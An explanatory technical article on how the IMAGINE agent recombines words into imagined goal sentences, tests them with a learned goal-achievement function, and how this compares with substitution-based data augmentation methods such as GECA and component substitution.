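# How agents recombine language into new goals, and whether those goals keep their intended meaning

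## Agents that set their own goals in words

An autotelic agent is a machine-learning agent that generates, chooses and practises its own goals, whereas most agents train on tasks set by a programmer. Some autotelic agents store their goals as sentences and make new ones by recombining words from the sentences they know. The best-studied is IMAGINE, a simulated agent that Colas, Karch and colleagues introduced in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020). It moves around a small two-dimensional world of animals, plants and furniture, where it can pick things up and make some of them grow.

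Suppose the agent has fed a lion and, on another occasion, picked up a cactus. A partner that watches the scene describes these outcomes with sentences such as "grow any animal" and "grasp any plant". The agent recombines these into a sentence it has never received, "grow any plant", and adopts it as a goal. This is an imagined goal, unlike "grasp any plant", which is a known goal because the agent received it as a description of something it did. Nobody has described a growing plant to the agent or will reward it for growing one, so it has to work out what the sentence means, try things out, and judge for itself whether it has succeeded.

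### A description and a success condition

IMAGINE learns by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives data about its situation, picks an action, and gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, so that it collects more reward over time. Usually the reward comes from outside the agent, like the score in a video game. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) explains that an autotelic agent contains both its own reward function and a mechanism for picking goals.

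*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R). The first part, z, is a compact description of the goal (in IMAGINE, 100 numbers that a small network computes from the sentence), and R is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. The agent needs z as an input to its policy to specify which of many goals to pursue, and without R it couldn't tell success from failure, so it would have no reward to learn from.

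A goal's success condition is the set of outcomes that count as achieving it. For "grow any plant", these are all the scenes in which at least one plant has grown. IMAGINE has no access to that set and instead uses a goal-achievement function, a classifier trained on the partner's descriptions. The classifier takes a scene and a goal and returns 1 or 0, which the agent receives as its reward. Colas and colleagues argue in the survey that the policy also gives a goal meaning, since it embodies what the agent must do to achieve that goal. These two meanings can differ, since an agent might recognise a grown plant without knowing how to grow one.

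Researchers still use the word "autotelic" now that many such agents run on language models. *HERAKLES* (2025) uses it in the same sense and cites recent systems in which a language model writes both a goal and its reward function. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which studies a language-model agent that sets its own tasks, cautions that the implementation or the system prompt always constrains the agent's goals. IMAGINE's goals were also constrained, because its designers chose all the words it received.

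### Practice from failed attempts

An agent that picks its own goals fails at most of them at first, so a yes-or-no reward teaches it very little. The standard remedy is hindsight replay, from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The paper's example is a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm would learn only that the shot failed. With hindsight replay, the agent can also learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

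In hindsight replay, the agent stores each step of an episode (the situation, the action, the next situation) with the goal it was pursuing. It then stores the same step with a different goal, such as the state in which the episode ended, and recomputes the reward for that goal. This is valid because a goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions chosen for a different goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem with a row of n switches, where each action flips one switch and every step that doesn't reach the target pattern earns a reward of −1. A standard algorithm could solve rows of up to 13 switches without hindsight replay and rows of up to 50 with it.

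*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the method: a binary reward, and a function that maps each state to the unique goal it achieves. The second assumption suits coordinates, since an object has one position, but not language, since one state can satisfy many sentences. In IMAGINE's vocabulary, an agent that ends an episode holding a red cat has met seven "grasp" goals, among them "grasp red cat", "grasp any living_thing" and "grasp any red thing". IMAGINE therefore uses its own goal-achievement function to find substitute goals. For each stored step, it scans 40 candidate sentences, including imagined goals, and with probability one half trains on one that fits the scene, if it finds one. An episode in which the agent happened to water a rose while pursuing another goal can become practice for "grow any plant", provided the function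 recognises what happened.

### Why sentences

Before IMAGINE, most agents that chose their own goals picked them from a space that an engineer had defined in advance, such as the possible target positions for a block. Others learned to generate goals, often as pictures, from what they had already seen. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018), the agent first collects camera images by acting at random. It uses them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and can expand a code back into an image. To set itself a goal, the agent draws a code at random from the distribution the network has learned. Its reward is the negative of the distance between the code of its current camera image and the code of the goal, so the reward rises as the two codes get closer.

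No person has to write a reward for this, and the method worked on a physical robot. But the goals come from a model of what the agent has already seen. In their survey, Colas and colleagues' main objection to this family of methods is that the agents can sample only within the range of goals they have already met, which limits what they can discover. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) also notes that drawing codes this way assumes the agent can reach every encoded state from any starting point, but some of the resulting goals are physically implausible or out of reach.

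A sentence can describe an outcome that has never occurred, and it leaves most of the scene unspecified. A picture of a grown plant fixes the position, colour and size of everything in view, whereas "grow any plant" leaves all of these open. Colas and colleagues point out that picture goals would make little sense in a world that shuffles its contents, because an agent in a scene with three red cats could not reach a goal image showing dogs and lions. For the same reason, they judged that no easy or fair comparison with picture-based agents was possible. The case for language over pictures therefore rests on what each kind of goal can express, rather than on a head-to-head experiment. Recombination is also limited to words the agent has already heard.

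The inspiration came from the developmental psychologist Vygotsky, who observed that children talk to themselves while they work on a practical problem, and talk more as it gets harder. He also observed that with age the talk moves from following an action to planning it. Small children name a drawing once they have finished it, while older ones say beforehand what they will draw. In his account, children first use language with other people and later turn it on themselves. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) describes IMAGINE in the same two steps, with the agent first learning what sentences mean from its partner and then using language to set goals the partner never mentioned.

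### The Playground world

Colas and colleagues built a test world for IMAGINE called Playground. Each scene is a flat square containing three objects, drawn from 32 types: ten animals (including a fly and a human), ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, food and water. Every object is a shade of red, blue or green, with a random size and position. The agent can move and grasp objects. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows.

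The agent receives a list of numbers for each object instead of an image. The list gives the object's type, colour, position and size, and whether the agent is holding it. It also gives how these have changed since the episode began, so the agent can detect growth. The list doesn't include categories such as "plant", so the agent can learn that a rose and a cactus belong together only from how the partner uses the word.

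A small grammar generates the goals from three verbs. "Go" takes one of nine zones, as in "go bottom left". "Grasp" takes a colour or "any" followed by an object or category, or a phrase like "any red thing". "Grow" takes the same phrases, but its achievable goals involve only living things. Colas and colleagues count 256 achievable goals, though their printed word lists yield 255. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* concedes that an agent trained on patterns this simple is not fully proficient in language.

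The experimenters kept 64 of the achievable goals out of the partner's descriptions to test how the agent handles sentences it has never received.

| Held-out goals | Number | What the agent never hears |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp blue door, grasp red tree, grasp green dog, grow green dog | 4 | That colour with that object |
| Grasp or grow a flower | 8 | The word "flower" at all |
| Grasp an animal, using the word "animal" | 4 | "Grasp" with "animal" |
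| Grasp a fly | 4 | "Grasp" with "fly" |
| Grow a plant or living thing, by category or by name (flowers excepted) | 44 | "Grow" with any word that covers plants |

More than two thirds of the held-out goals concern growing plants, so an average score over them largely measures that one skill. The eight flower goals also test something different, because they contain an unfamiliar word, whereas the other 56 contain only familiar words in unfamiliar combinations.

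The social partner is a script that stands in for a parent or caregiver. At the end of each episode, it checks the final scene and gives every true description of what the agent has achieved, except those on the held-out list. It makes no mistakes and, in the standard set-up, never misses an episode. It gives no instructions or rewards. The agent turns a description such as "you grasp red door" into a goal by deleting "you".

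Before the episode starts, the script also arranges the scene so that the agent can achieve the goal it has announced. It adds any object the sentence names and, for a "grow" goal, a supply, which is water if the goal concerns a plant. So although the script never describes a plant growing, it makes water available whenever the agent sets out to grow one. Colas and colleagues defend this as a model of how parents set up tasks slightly beyond a child's present ability. It still gives the agent a good deal of help, and that help depends on knowledge of plants that the agent doesn't have.

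A little information about the held-out goals may also leak into training. "Grow any red thing" is not on the held-out list, so under its rules the script should give that description when a red rose grows. The agent would then have some evidence that growing a rose counts as growing something, though never from a description that calls the rose a plant.

### Reading a new sentence correctly

Agents that set their own goals in words depend on systematic generalization, the ability to correctly interpret familiar words in combinations never met in training. The classic statement of the idea is Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which observes that any native speaker of English who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, because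 each phrase in it is a separate item to learn. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that native speakers build sentences from parts, and that a word makes roughly the same contribution to meaning wherever it appears. Idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

They meant this as an argument against neural networks as models of the mind, on the grounds that nothing in such a network guarantees systematic behaviour. IMAGINE consists of neural networks, so experiments are needed to determine whether it interprets "grow any plant" as an English speaker would.

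The test in Playground is deliberately awkward. "Grow" has the same success condition for a lion and a rose, that the object gets bigger, but the way to achieve it differs. An agent that correctly extends the word from animals to plants will recognise a plant that has grown, but will still have no reason to bring it water rather than food.

For any recombined goal, we therefore need to ask whether the agent interprets the new sentence correctly, and by whose standard. In Playground, the designers' code sets the standard, since the simulator determines when a plant has grown and doesn't allow lamps to grow. Elsewhere, the natural standard is the intended meaning, which is the success condition a competent speaker would give the sentence in that setting, but there is no simulator to check it against.

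## How new goal sentences are made from known ones

IMAGINE makes new goal sentences with a short procedure that Colas and colleagues call the construction grammar heuristic. The name comes from a school of linguistics which holds that children first imitate whole phrases, then discover which words can replace one another in them, and later learn more abstract patterns. IMAGINE uses only the second of these steps, word replacement. When two known goals differ by a single word, the procedure treats those two words as equivalent and swaps them in other sentences. It uses no information about the scene, so it handles words purely as labels.

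### Comparing, merging and swapping

The procedure has two stages. In the first, it takes the known goal sentences one at a time and compares each with a list of stored sentences, or templates. The list starts empty. A sentence that differs from every template by at least two words becomes a template. If a sentence differs from some template by exactly one word, the procedure marks the two differing words as equivalent and doesn't store the sentence.

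The procedure groups equivalent words into sets. If neither word in an equivalent pair belongs to a set yet, the pair starts a new one. Otherwise, every set that contains one of the words also receives the other. The procedure can therefore group words it never compared. If "grasp red lion" is a template, and "grasp blue lion" and "grasp any lion" come after it, "blue" and "any" end up in the same set because each was matched with "red". When a new pair links two existing sets, each set gains the linking word it lacked, but the sets stay separate.

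In the second stage, the procedure makes every sentence that differs from a template by one word, using a replacement from the same set as the original word. It keeps the sentences that aren't already known goals. IMAGINE repeats both stages after every episode, so it updates the imagined goals as the known goals change.

Three sentences are enough to see it work:

| Known goal | Comparison with the templates | Result |
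|---|---|---|
| grasp red lion | There are no templates yet | Becomes a template |
| grow red lion | One word away from "grasp red lion" | "Grasp" and "grow" become equivalent |
| grasp green tree | Two words away from "grasp red lion" | Becomes a template |

The procedure then replaces "grasp" with "grow" in both templates. "Grasp red lion" becomes "grow red lion", which is already known, so the procedure discards it. "Grasp green tree" becomes "grow green tree", which is new and is one of the 64 held-out goals.

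The order of the sentences can affect the outcome, because the procedure compares each one only with the templates. If the order is "grasp red lion", "grow red lion", "grow red cat", the first and third sentences become templates, "grasp" and "grow" become equivalent, and the procedure produces "grasp red cat". If "grow red lion" comes first, it becomes the only template, since the other two sentences are each one word away from it. The procedure then finds two equivalences ("grow" with "grasp", and "lion" with "cat") but produces no new sentence. A single swap in the template gives one of the other two known sentences, and reaching "grasp red cat" would take two swaps.

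New sentences are always as long as the known ones they come from. The procedure works only from known goals, so an imagined goal can't be used to make another unless the partner later describes it.

### What comes out

Colas and colleagues ran the heuristic on the full set of sentences that the partner can give. It produced 136 new ones:

| Kind of sentence | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out achievable goals | 56 | grow any plant, grasp red tree |
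| "Grow" with furniture or supplies | 56 | grow any lamp, grow red water |
| "Go" with a pair of zone words that Playground doesn't use | 12 | go left bottom, go center top |
| Ill-formed | 12 | go left right, grasp red blue thing |

The paper uses two measures to describe any method of imagining goals. Coverage is the share of the held-out achievable goals that the agent imagines, here 56 of 64, or 87.5%. The eight missing goals all contain "flower", a word the agent never receives and so can't swap in. Precision is the share of imagined goals that the agent could achieve in the environment. The paper reports 45%, but 56 of 136 is 41%. Excluding the 12 ill-formed sentences would give 56 of 124, or 45%, though the paper doesn't explain the figure.

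Coverage is high largely because Playground's sentences are short and every held-out goal made of familiar words is a single swap away from a sentence the partner gives. The count of failures is also a little strict. "Go left bottom" counts as unachievable because Playground's grammar has only "go bottom left", but an English speaker would probably take both to mean the same corner. Both measures also require a complete list of achievable goals, which Playground's designers had but nobody has for ordinary English.

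With low precision, the agent spends time on goals it can't achieve. When imagination is on, IMAGINE draws half of its goals from the imagined ones. If it draws evenly among them, it spends roughly 30% of its episodes on unachievable goals. In a later experiment, lowering the precision further seemed to undo the benefit of imagining goals.

### Why the errors occur

All 80 failures happen because the procedure finds that two words are interchangeable in one sentence and then swaps them in every sentence. "Go left" and "go bottom" are both goals, so it treats "left" and "bottom" as equivalent and turns "go bottom right" into "go left right". "Grasp any cat" and "grasp blue cat" are also both goals, so it treats "any" and "blue" as equivalent and turns "grasp any red thing" into "grasp blue red thing". Similarly, "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable before "red lion" but not before "any lamp".

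A better grammar would remove the ill-formed sentences, but not "grow any lamp". The agent receives "grasp any rose" and "grasp any lamp", but never "grow" with either word. Taken one at a time, the sentences it receives give it no reason to accept "grow any rose" and reject "grow any lamp". Yet goals of these two kinds make up most of the output. 44 of the good goals are about growing plants or living things, and 56 of the bad ones are about growing furniture or supplies.

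The partner's descriptions include "grasp any living_thing" when the agent holds a rose or a lion, but never when it holds a lamp. A procedure that recorded which descriptions arrived together could use this to group roses with lions. IMAGINE's procedure can't, because it works from a list of sentences that doesn't show which ones arrived together.

### When one shared context is enough

The idea of grouping words by what can replace them is much older than IMAGINE. *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages* (Clark and Eyraud, 2007) traces it to the linguist Zellig Harris in the 1950s and works out exactly when it is safe. The paper treats a language L as a set of strings. A context of a string u is a pair (l, r), the material to the left and right of u, such that lur belongs to L.

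Clark and Eyraud point out that informal accounts of substitution tend to confuse sharing at least one context with sharing all contexts. If u and v share all their contexts, exchanging them never turns a sentence of L into a non-sentence. A learner needs to know that this holds, but from a finite sample it can observe only that u and v share some contexts. Clark and Eyraud call a language substitutable if any two strings with one context in common have every context in common.

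Yoshinaka states the resulting inference in *Efficiently Learnable Subclasses of Multiple Context-Free Grammars*. If x₁y₁z₁, x₁y₂z₁ and x₂y₁z₂ all belong to the language, then so does x₂y₂z₂. IMAGINE's trace has this form, where y₁ is "grasp", y₂ is "grow", z₁ is "red lion", z₂ is "green tree", and x₁ and x₂ are empty. The known goals "grasp red lion", "grow red lion" and "grasp green tree" then yield "grow green tree".

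Playground's language isn't substitutable, and its "go" sentences are enough to prove it:

- "Left" can follow "go", "go top" or "go bottom", and nothing comes after it.
- "Bottom" can follow only "go", and what comes after it is either nothing, "left" or "right".

"Left" and "bottom" share one context, since "go left" and "go bottom" are both goals. They don't share the others, because "go bottom right" is a goal and "go left right" isn't. If L contains only the achievable goals, "grasp" and "grow" also break the condition, because they share the context "red lion" but not "any lamp".

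Clark and Eyraud study a learner that is given only correct sentences from a substitutable language with a context-free grammar (one whose rules expand each symbol regardless of what surrounds it). They prove that the learner never generates a string outside the language, and that it generates the whole language once its sample contains a certain finite set of examples. The guarantee can fail even for very simple languages outside this class. For example, the language containing only "a" and "aa" isn't substitutable, and the learner generalizes from those two strings to any number of a's.

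A small change can sometimes make a language substitutable. Strings of a's followed by the same number of b's don't form a substitutable language, but they do if a c always marks the middle. Similarly, if each of Playground's nine zones had its own single word, such as "bottom-right", swaps among "go" sentences would produce no errors. The impossible "grow" goals would remain, since they come from how Playground's world works.

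Swapping can also get difficult cases right. Clark and Eyraud gave their learner six simple sentences, including "the man died", "the man who is hungry died" and "is the man hungry?". From these it derived the question "is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" and correctly rejected "is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?". It could do this because "the man" and "the man who is hungry" share a context, as do "hungry" and "ordering dinner". Some linguists had argued that children hear too few examples of this pattern to learn it, so they must be born knowing it. But Clark and Eyraud concede that grammars learned this way "overgenerate radically", and that with more realistic samples the learner would eventually produce the incorrect question too.

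### Swapping the answer along with the words

GECA, the method in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019), uses almost the same rule, but to create extra training examples for a network that turns one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into Spanish. If two fragments occur in the same surroundings somewhere in the data, GECA can replace one with the other wherever it occurs. The fragments may have gaps, so "picks ... up" can replace "puts ... down".

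In such data every sentence comes with an output, and when GECA swaps part of the sentence, it also swaps the matching part of the output. Andreas illustrates this with an invented verb, "dax". Suppose the data pair "I sing" with "Canto", "I sing marvelously" with "Canto maravillosamente", and "I dax marvelously" with "Dajo maravillosamente". GECA then creates the sentence "I dax" and its translation, "Dajo". The surrounding words have to match in both the sentence and the output, which is a stricter test than matching the sentence alone.

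He tested GECA on SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands for measuring systematic generalization, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). Each command has one correct sequence of actions, such as JUMP JUMP JUMP for "jump thrice". In the "jump" test, the training data contain "jump" only by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear both alone and in longer commands such as "walk twice". The network must then carry out "jump twice" and thousands of other combinations. This tests the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn described, since someone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" should easily understand "jump twice".

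Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs on the "jump" test, and the best scored 1.2%. On the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best scored 90.3%. They suggest the networks did better with "turn left" because the left-turn action also occurs in the outputs of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had already seen it in combination. Adding longer "jump" commands to the training data raised the score gradually, to 38.3% with 8 of them and 88.4% with 32. These networks could generalize, but they needed many more examples than a learner who had grasped the rule would, and GECA supplies extra examples.

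In the "jump" data, "jump", "walk", "run" and "look" each appear alone as a command, so GECA puts "jump" in place of the other verbs in longer commands and changes the outputs to match. This added only 395 examples to the original 12,620, many of them unrelated to jumping, but average accuracy rose from 0.00 to 0.87. Only 5% of the test commands were among the added examples, so the network got most of the others right without training on them. The result also depends on very little evidence. Andreas notes that without the three one-word commands "walk", "run" and "look", GECA would create no new uses of "jump" and accuracy would fall back to zero.

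The test is now mainly of historical interest. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) described it as already solved by several specialized methods, though still hard for conventional networks.

Andreas calls GECA's rule "obviously wrong" as a general principle of language. In written English, "record" is both a noun and a verb, so under the rule it would count as evidence that many nouns and verbs are interchangeable. Mandarin has two words for "but", *kěshì* and *dànshì*, but only *kěshì* can also mean "very" in certain constructions, so the two aren't always interchangeable. He defends the method on practical grounds, arguing that it helps as long as its mistakes do less harm than the shortage of data it relieves.

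How often the mistakes occur depends on the material. Andreas checked 100 new examples made from a set of questions about US geography, each paired with a database query. In 98 of them the question matched its query, although some asked for nonsense, such as the population of an area. He also checked 100 sentences made from plain text, with no queries attached. Of these, 79 were grammatical but only 51 made acceptable sense; one placed Scots-Irish traders in the late Triassic. The two checks used different texts and different criteria, so the gap doesn't measure how much the queries help. IMAGINE is closer to the second case, because it swaps words in sentences that have nothing attached.

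### When a swap is guaranteed to work

In *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, Akyürek and Andreas (2022) ask what would make such swaps reliable. They start from a lexicon that records each symbol's type and which symbols correspond in meaning. For example, the word "yellow" corresponds to the code for yellow in an image. They call a task compositional, relative to a lexicon, if these types and correspondences are enough to decide whether an example is well-formed, regardless of which individual words it contains.

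Swapping two words of the same type throughout an example, along with everything that corresponds to them, leaves the types and correspondences unchanged. A well-formed example therefore stays well-formed.

The exchange has to go both ways to keep the answer correct. For example, a picture might have one yellow and one green object, with the question "How many yellow objects?" and the answer 1. If yellow and green trade places in both the picture and the question, the answer is still 1. If yellow replaces green, the picture has two yellow objects and the stored answer is wrong. Akyürek and Andreas compared both kinds of swap on questions about pictures, using a test that reverses the colours cubes and cylinders had in training. Accuracy was 73.3% without extra examples, 84.4% with one-way replacement and 85.9% with two-way exchange, so one-way replacement gave most of the benefit despite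 its errors. The difference was larger on counting questions, where accuracy was 76.7% with one-way replacement and 80.1% with two-way exchange.

The guarantee depends on the types chosen. If every word had its own type, any task would count as compositional, but no swaps would be possible. In practice, Akyürek and Andreas assign types by Clark and Eyraud's method, linking words that share at least one context, which reintroduces the risky assumption. A well-formed example can also describe something absurd. Their method turned "The teacher hunted Emma" into "The bun hunted Emma", with a correct logical form.

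Applying the theory to Playground shows how heavily IMAGINE's swaps rely on assumptions. Suppose a well-formed example pairs a description with a possible final scene that it fits. Exchanging "lion" and "cat" in both the description and the scene works, because a grown lion becomes a grown cat. Exchanging "lion" and "lamp" produces a grown lamp, which the simulator never allows, so the two words can't share a type. Even "lion" and "rose" can't be exchanged on their own, because the word "animal" would then apply to a rose. Turning "grow any animal" into "grow any plant" would require exchanging the two category words and all their members together. It would also require knowing beforehand that plants can grow, which the agent is trying to find out.

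### Longer pieces

IMAGINE exchanges single words, as do Akyürek and Andreas, so neither method can produce a sentence longer than those it starts with. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization*, remove this limit with component substitution, which exchanges unbroken stretches of text of any length, along with the matching parts of the output. In a question about the population of the largest state, it can replace "largest" with "largest city in the smallest", which makes both the question and its matching query longer.

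Two stretches of words can be swapped if their first words belong to the same class and their last words do too. Each stretch must also be a complete unit of meaning, which rules out "the yard ate the cake" when it is taken from a sentence in which a bird ate the cake. For SCAN, Li and colleagues still put words in the same class when they share a context.

They compared the methods on the same kind of network. Besides the "jump" test, they used SCAN's length test, in which the network trains on commands of up to 22 actions and is tested on commands of 24 or more, and COGS, in which the network must produce the logical form of English sentences.

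| Test | No added examples | GECA | Two-way word swaps | Component substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN "jump" | 1.3% | 95.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SCAN length | 12.5% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 85.6% |
| COGS | 55.4% | 48.0% | 81.4% | 91.8% |

The "jump" test requires only a new word in a familiar position, so each of the three methods solves it completely or nearly so. On the length test, only component substitution helps much. On COGS, careless swapping can be worse than none, although individual runs varied by four or five points. Li and colleagues also trained a second network to pick the swaps that are hardest for the main network, which raised the length score to 97.1%.

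### A sentence with nothing attached

All of these methods produce an output for each new sentence. When GECA creates "jump twice", it also creates the correct actions, and the network can learn from the pair. IMAGINE, by contrast, creates only the sentence, such as "grow green tree". A bad swap in GECA can therefore teach the network a wrong answer, while one in IMAGINE gives the agent a goal it can't achieve.

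IMAGINE couldn't easily use the same remedy. In place of an output, it would need a scene labelled as showing a grown green tree, and the partner never provides that label. The agent could make such a scene by taking one with a grown lion and changing the lion's type and colour to those of a green tree, but the same method would also produce a grown lamp. The agent instead has to rely on its goal-achievement function to judge which scenes fit the new sentence.

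## How a new goal sentence gets a success test

IMAGINE uses a single goal-achievement function to test every goal. The function accepts any sentence and any scene, so an imagined goal has a test as soon as the agent composes it. But the agent has no labelled examples for that sentence, so the test is right only if the function correctly combines what it learned about the words from other sentences.

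### From sentence to verdict

The function reaches its verdict in four steps:

1. A recurrent network reads the sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. The final summary is z, the list of 100 numbers that represents the goal.
2. A single-layer network converts z into an attention vector, α, which holds one number between 0 and 1 for each feature of an object.
3. The function multiplies each object's features by α and passes the result to a small network, f, which estimates the probability that this object satisfies the goal. Every object goes through the same f.
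4. A logical OR combines the probabilities. The verdict is 1 if at least one of them is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

For a scene with three objects, this gives:

R(s, z) = OR( f(s₁ ⊙ α), f(s₂ ⊙ α), f(s₃ ⊙ α) )

Here R is the goal-achievement function, s is the whole scene, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the parts of it that concern each object. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Each of these parts contains 84 numbers. Half describe the object and the agent's own position and gripper, and the other half give the changes in these since the episode began. The object's type takes up 32 numbers in the first half, with a 1 for its own type and a 0 for each of the other 31.

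The sentence reaches f only through α, so it can only turn features up or down. Colas and colleagues inspected the attention vectors after training and found that a sentence naming a type of object turns down the entry for that type and leaves the other types high. In "grasp red tree", one of the held-out goals, this would mean turning down the "tree" entry. That is the only type entry where a tree has a 1, so all 32 of its type entries end up near 0, while a cat keeps its 1. The network f can therefore treat a row of near-zeros as a match. Scaling the three colour values can separate red objects from green ones in a similar way. The vector α must also preserve the entry for whether the agent is holding the object.

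Suppose the agent is holding a red tree, with a green tree and a red cat nearby. The probabilities below are invented, but they show what a correct function would do:

| Object | A tree? | Red? | Held? | Probability from f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.96 |
| Green tree | Yes | No | No | 0.02 |
| Red cat | No | Yes | No | 0.03 |

One probability is above 0.5, so the verdict is 1. If the agent put the tree down and picked up the cat, the scene would still contain a tree, something red and something held, but no single object would be all three, so every probability would be low and the verdict would be 0. A network that took in the whole scene at once would have to learn not to mix up properties of different objects, but this design prevents that mistake from the start.

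Goals such as "go top" don't concern an object. They still fit the design because each object's 84 numbers include the agent's position, and α gives that position more weight for these goals.

The OR is a small network that Colas and colleagues trained beforehand to imitate the logical operation. Using a network lets errors in the verdict pass back through every step during training and adjust the sentence encoder too. The OR also limits what a goal can mean, because it only checks whether at least one object passes. The design can therefore express "grow any plant" but not "grow every plant".

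It also cannot compare two objects. *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (Karch, Colas and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by giving f two objects at a time, so that four objects produce six pairs. It added goals such as "grasp any right_of dog thing", which the agent achieves by grasping an object that started to the right of a dog. The function did very well on the held-out goals of this kind, but there were only two.

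### Labels from what the partner says and leaves out

At the end of each episode, the agent pairs the final scene with each of the partner's descriptions, as positive examples. It also pairs the scene with every known goal the partner didn't mention, as negative examples. If the agent ends an episode holding a red cat and already knows the goal "grasp red lion", it records that this goal was not achieved.

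The agent can safely treat a missing description as a failure only because the partner gives every true description it is allowed to give. If the partner sometimes left one out, the agent would label some successes as failures. When Colas and colleagues tested a less thorough partner, they had it give one true and one false description per episode, so the agent didn't have to infer failures from missing descriptions.

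Positive examples are scarce at first, because an agent that moves at random seldom achieves anything specific. A function trained on 50,000 random episodes performed poorly. The agent needs some skill to produce positive examples and a working function to acquire that skill, so IMAGINE trains the agent and the function together. It updates the function every 1,200 episodes, and a fifth of the examples it uses for each sentence are positive. Agents trained this way eventually performed about as well as agents given a fully trained function from the start.

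None of this training covers the held-out goals. Suppose the agent is holding a red tree. The partner says "grasp any tree" and "grasp any red thing", among other things, but never "grasp red tree". So that sentence never gets a positive label, and it never gets a negative one because the agent draws negatives only from known goals. If the function rejects the red tree or accepts a red bush, no label corrects the error. Later training on other sentences may change these outputs, but only because all sentences share the same networks. The check that decides when to stop each update also relies on the partner's labels, so it can't detect errors on imagined goals.

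The same is true of imagined goals that make no sense. For "grow any lamp", a function that looks for a change in a lamp's size would correctly reject every scene in Playground. But "grasp blue red thing" has no correct test, and the function still returns verdicts for it. Colas and colleagues suggest, as future work, training several functions and comparing their verdicts. The functions should mostly agree about a meaningful goal, because its interpretation follows from related known goals, and disagree about a meaningless one. Agreement wouldn't guarantee a correct interpretation, because functions trained on the same descriptions could all make the same mistake.

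### Five kinds of new sentence

The 64 held-out goals test five kinds of generalization. The outcomes below are for recognising success, when the function learns alongside the policy:

| What is new | Example | What the agent has learned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour with an object | grasp red tree | Grasping other red things and trees of other colours | Good |
| An unknown noun | grasp red flower | Grasping red things, but not the word "flower" | Fails |
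| A verb with a category | grasp any animal | Growing animals and grasping other things | Good |
| A verb with an object | grasp any fly | Growing flies and grasping other things | Good |
| A verb whose dynamics change | grow any plant | Growing animals and grasping plants | Good, though achieving the goal is harder |

The agent has encountered flowers, and the partner calls them plants and living things, but the agent hasn't linked them to the word "flower", and recombining other words can't supply that link. The unfamiliar word also disturbs the encoding of the whole sentence. The encoder's settings for "flower" are still at their random starting values, so "red" may not have its usual effect in "grasp red flower". This failure does little harm in practice, since IMAGINE never imagines goals containing unfamiliar words.

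"Grasp any fly" and "grow any plant" both combine a known verb with a known noun, but Colas and colleagues expected the second to be harder for two reasons. First, the agent has to extend "grow" to nearly all the plants and their categories at once, whereas it only has to extend "grasp" to one more object. Second, food worked on the things the agent had already learned to grow, but it doesn't work on plants. This second difficulty affects the policy much more than the goal-achievement function.

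### What the scores imply for the reward

The scores are more mixed than "good" suggests. Colas and colleagues measured them separately from policy learning, using 50,000 episodes from an agent that already had some skill. They trained each function on the final scenes of some episodes and tested it on scenes from any point in other episodes.

| Design of the function | F1 on training goals | F1 on held-out goals |
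|---|---|---|
| Scores each object separately | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
| Takes in the whole scene at once | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

F1 is a measure for cases where positives are rare. If a goal holds in only 2% of scenes, a function that always returns 0 is 98% accurate but useless. F1 leaves out correct rejections and combines precision and recall. Precision here is the share of positive verdicts that are correct (unlike precision of imagination, which concerns whether goals are achievable). Recall is the share of real successes that the function detects.

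F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect function and 0 for one that never recognises a success. For a single goal, an F1 of 0.98 means about one mistake for every 25 successes the function correctly recognises. An F1 of 0.64 means nine mistakes for every eight successes correctly recognised.

These mistakes can be false rewards or missed successes, and F1 doesn't distinguish them. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.64 would mean that 36% of the agent's rewards were false and the function missed 36% of its real successes. But a function could also score 0.64 if it gave no false rewards and missed 53% of successes, or if it caught every success and 53% of its rewards were false. Missed successes slow the agent's learning, while false rewards may teach it to do the wrong thing.

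The share of false rewards also depends on how often the agent succeeds. For example, suppose a reward function accepts 90% of successes and 1% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 100 scenes out of 1,000, it gets 90 correct rewards and 9 false ones. If it succeeds in only 10, it gets 9 correct rewards and about 10 false ones. An agent that has just imagined a goal will probably succeed rarely, so its early rewards may be less reliable than a test on a skilled agent's episodes suggests. Hindsight replay could make this worse, because IMAGINE selects substitute goals that the function accepts, so the agent will practise a sentence too often if the function accepts it too easily.

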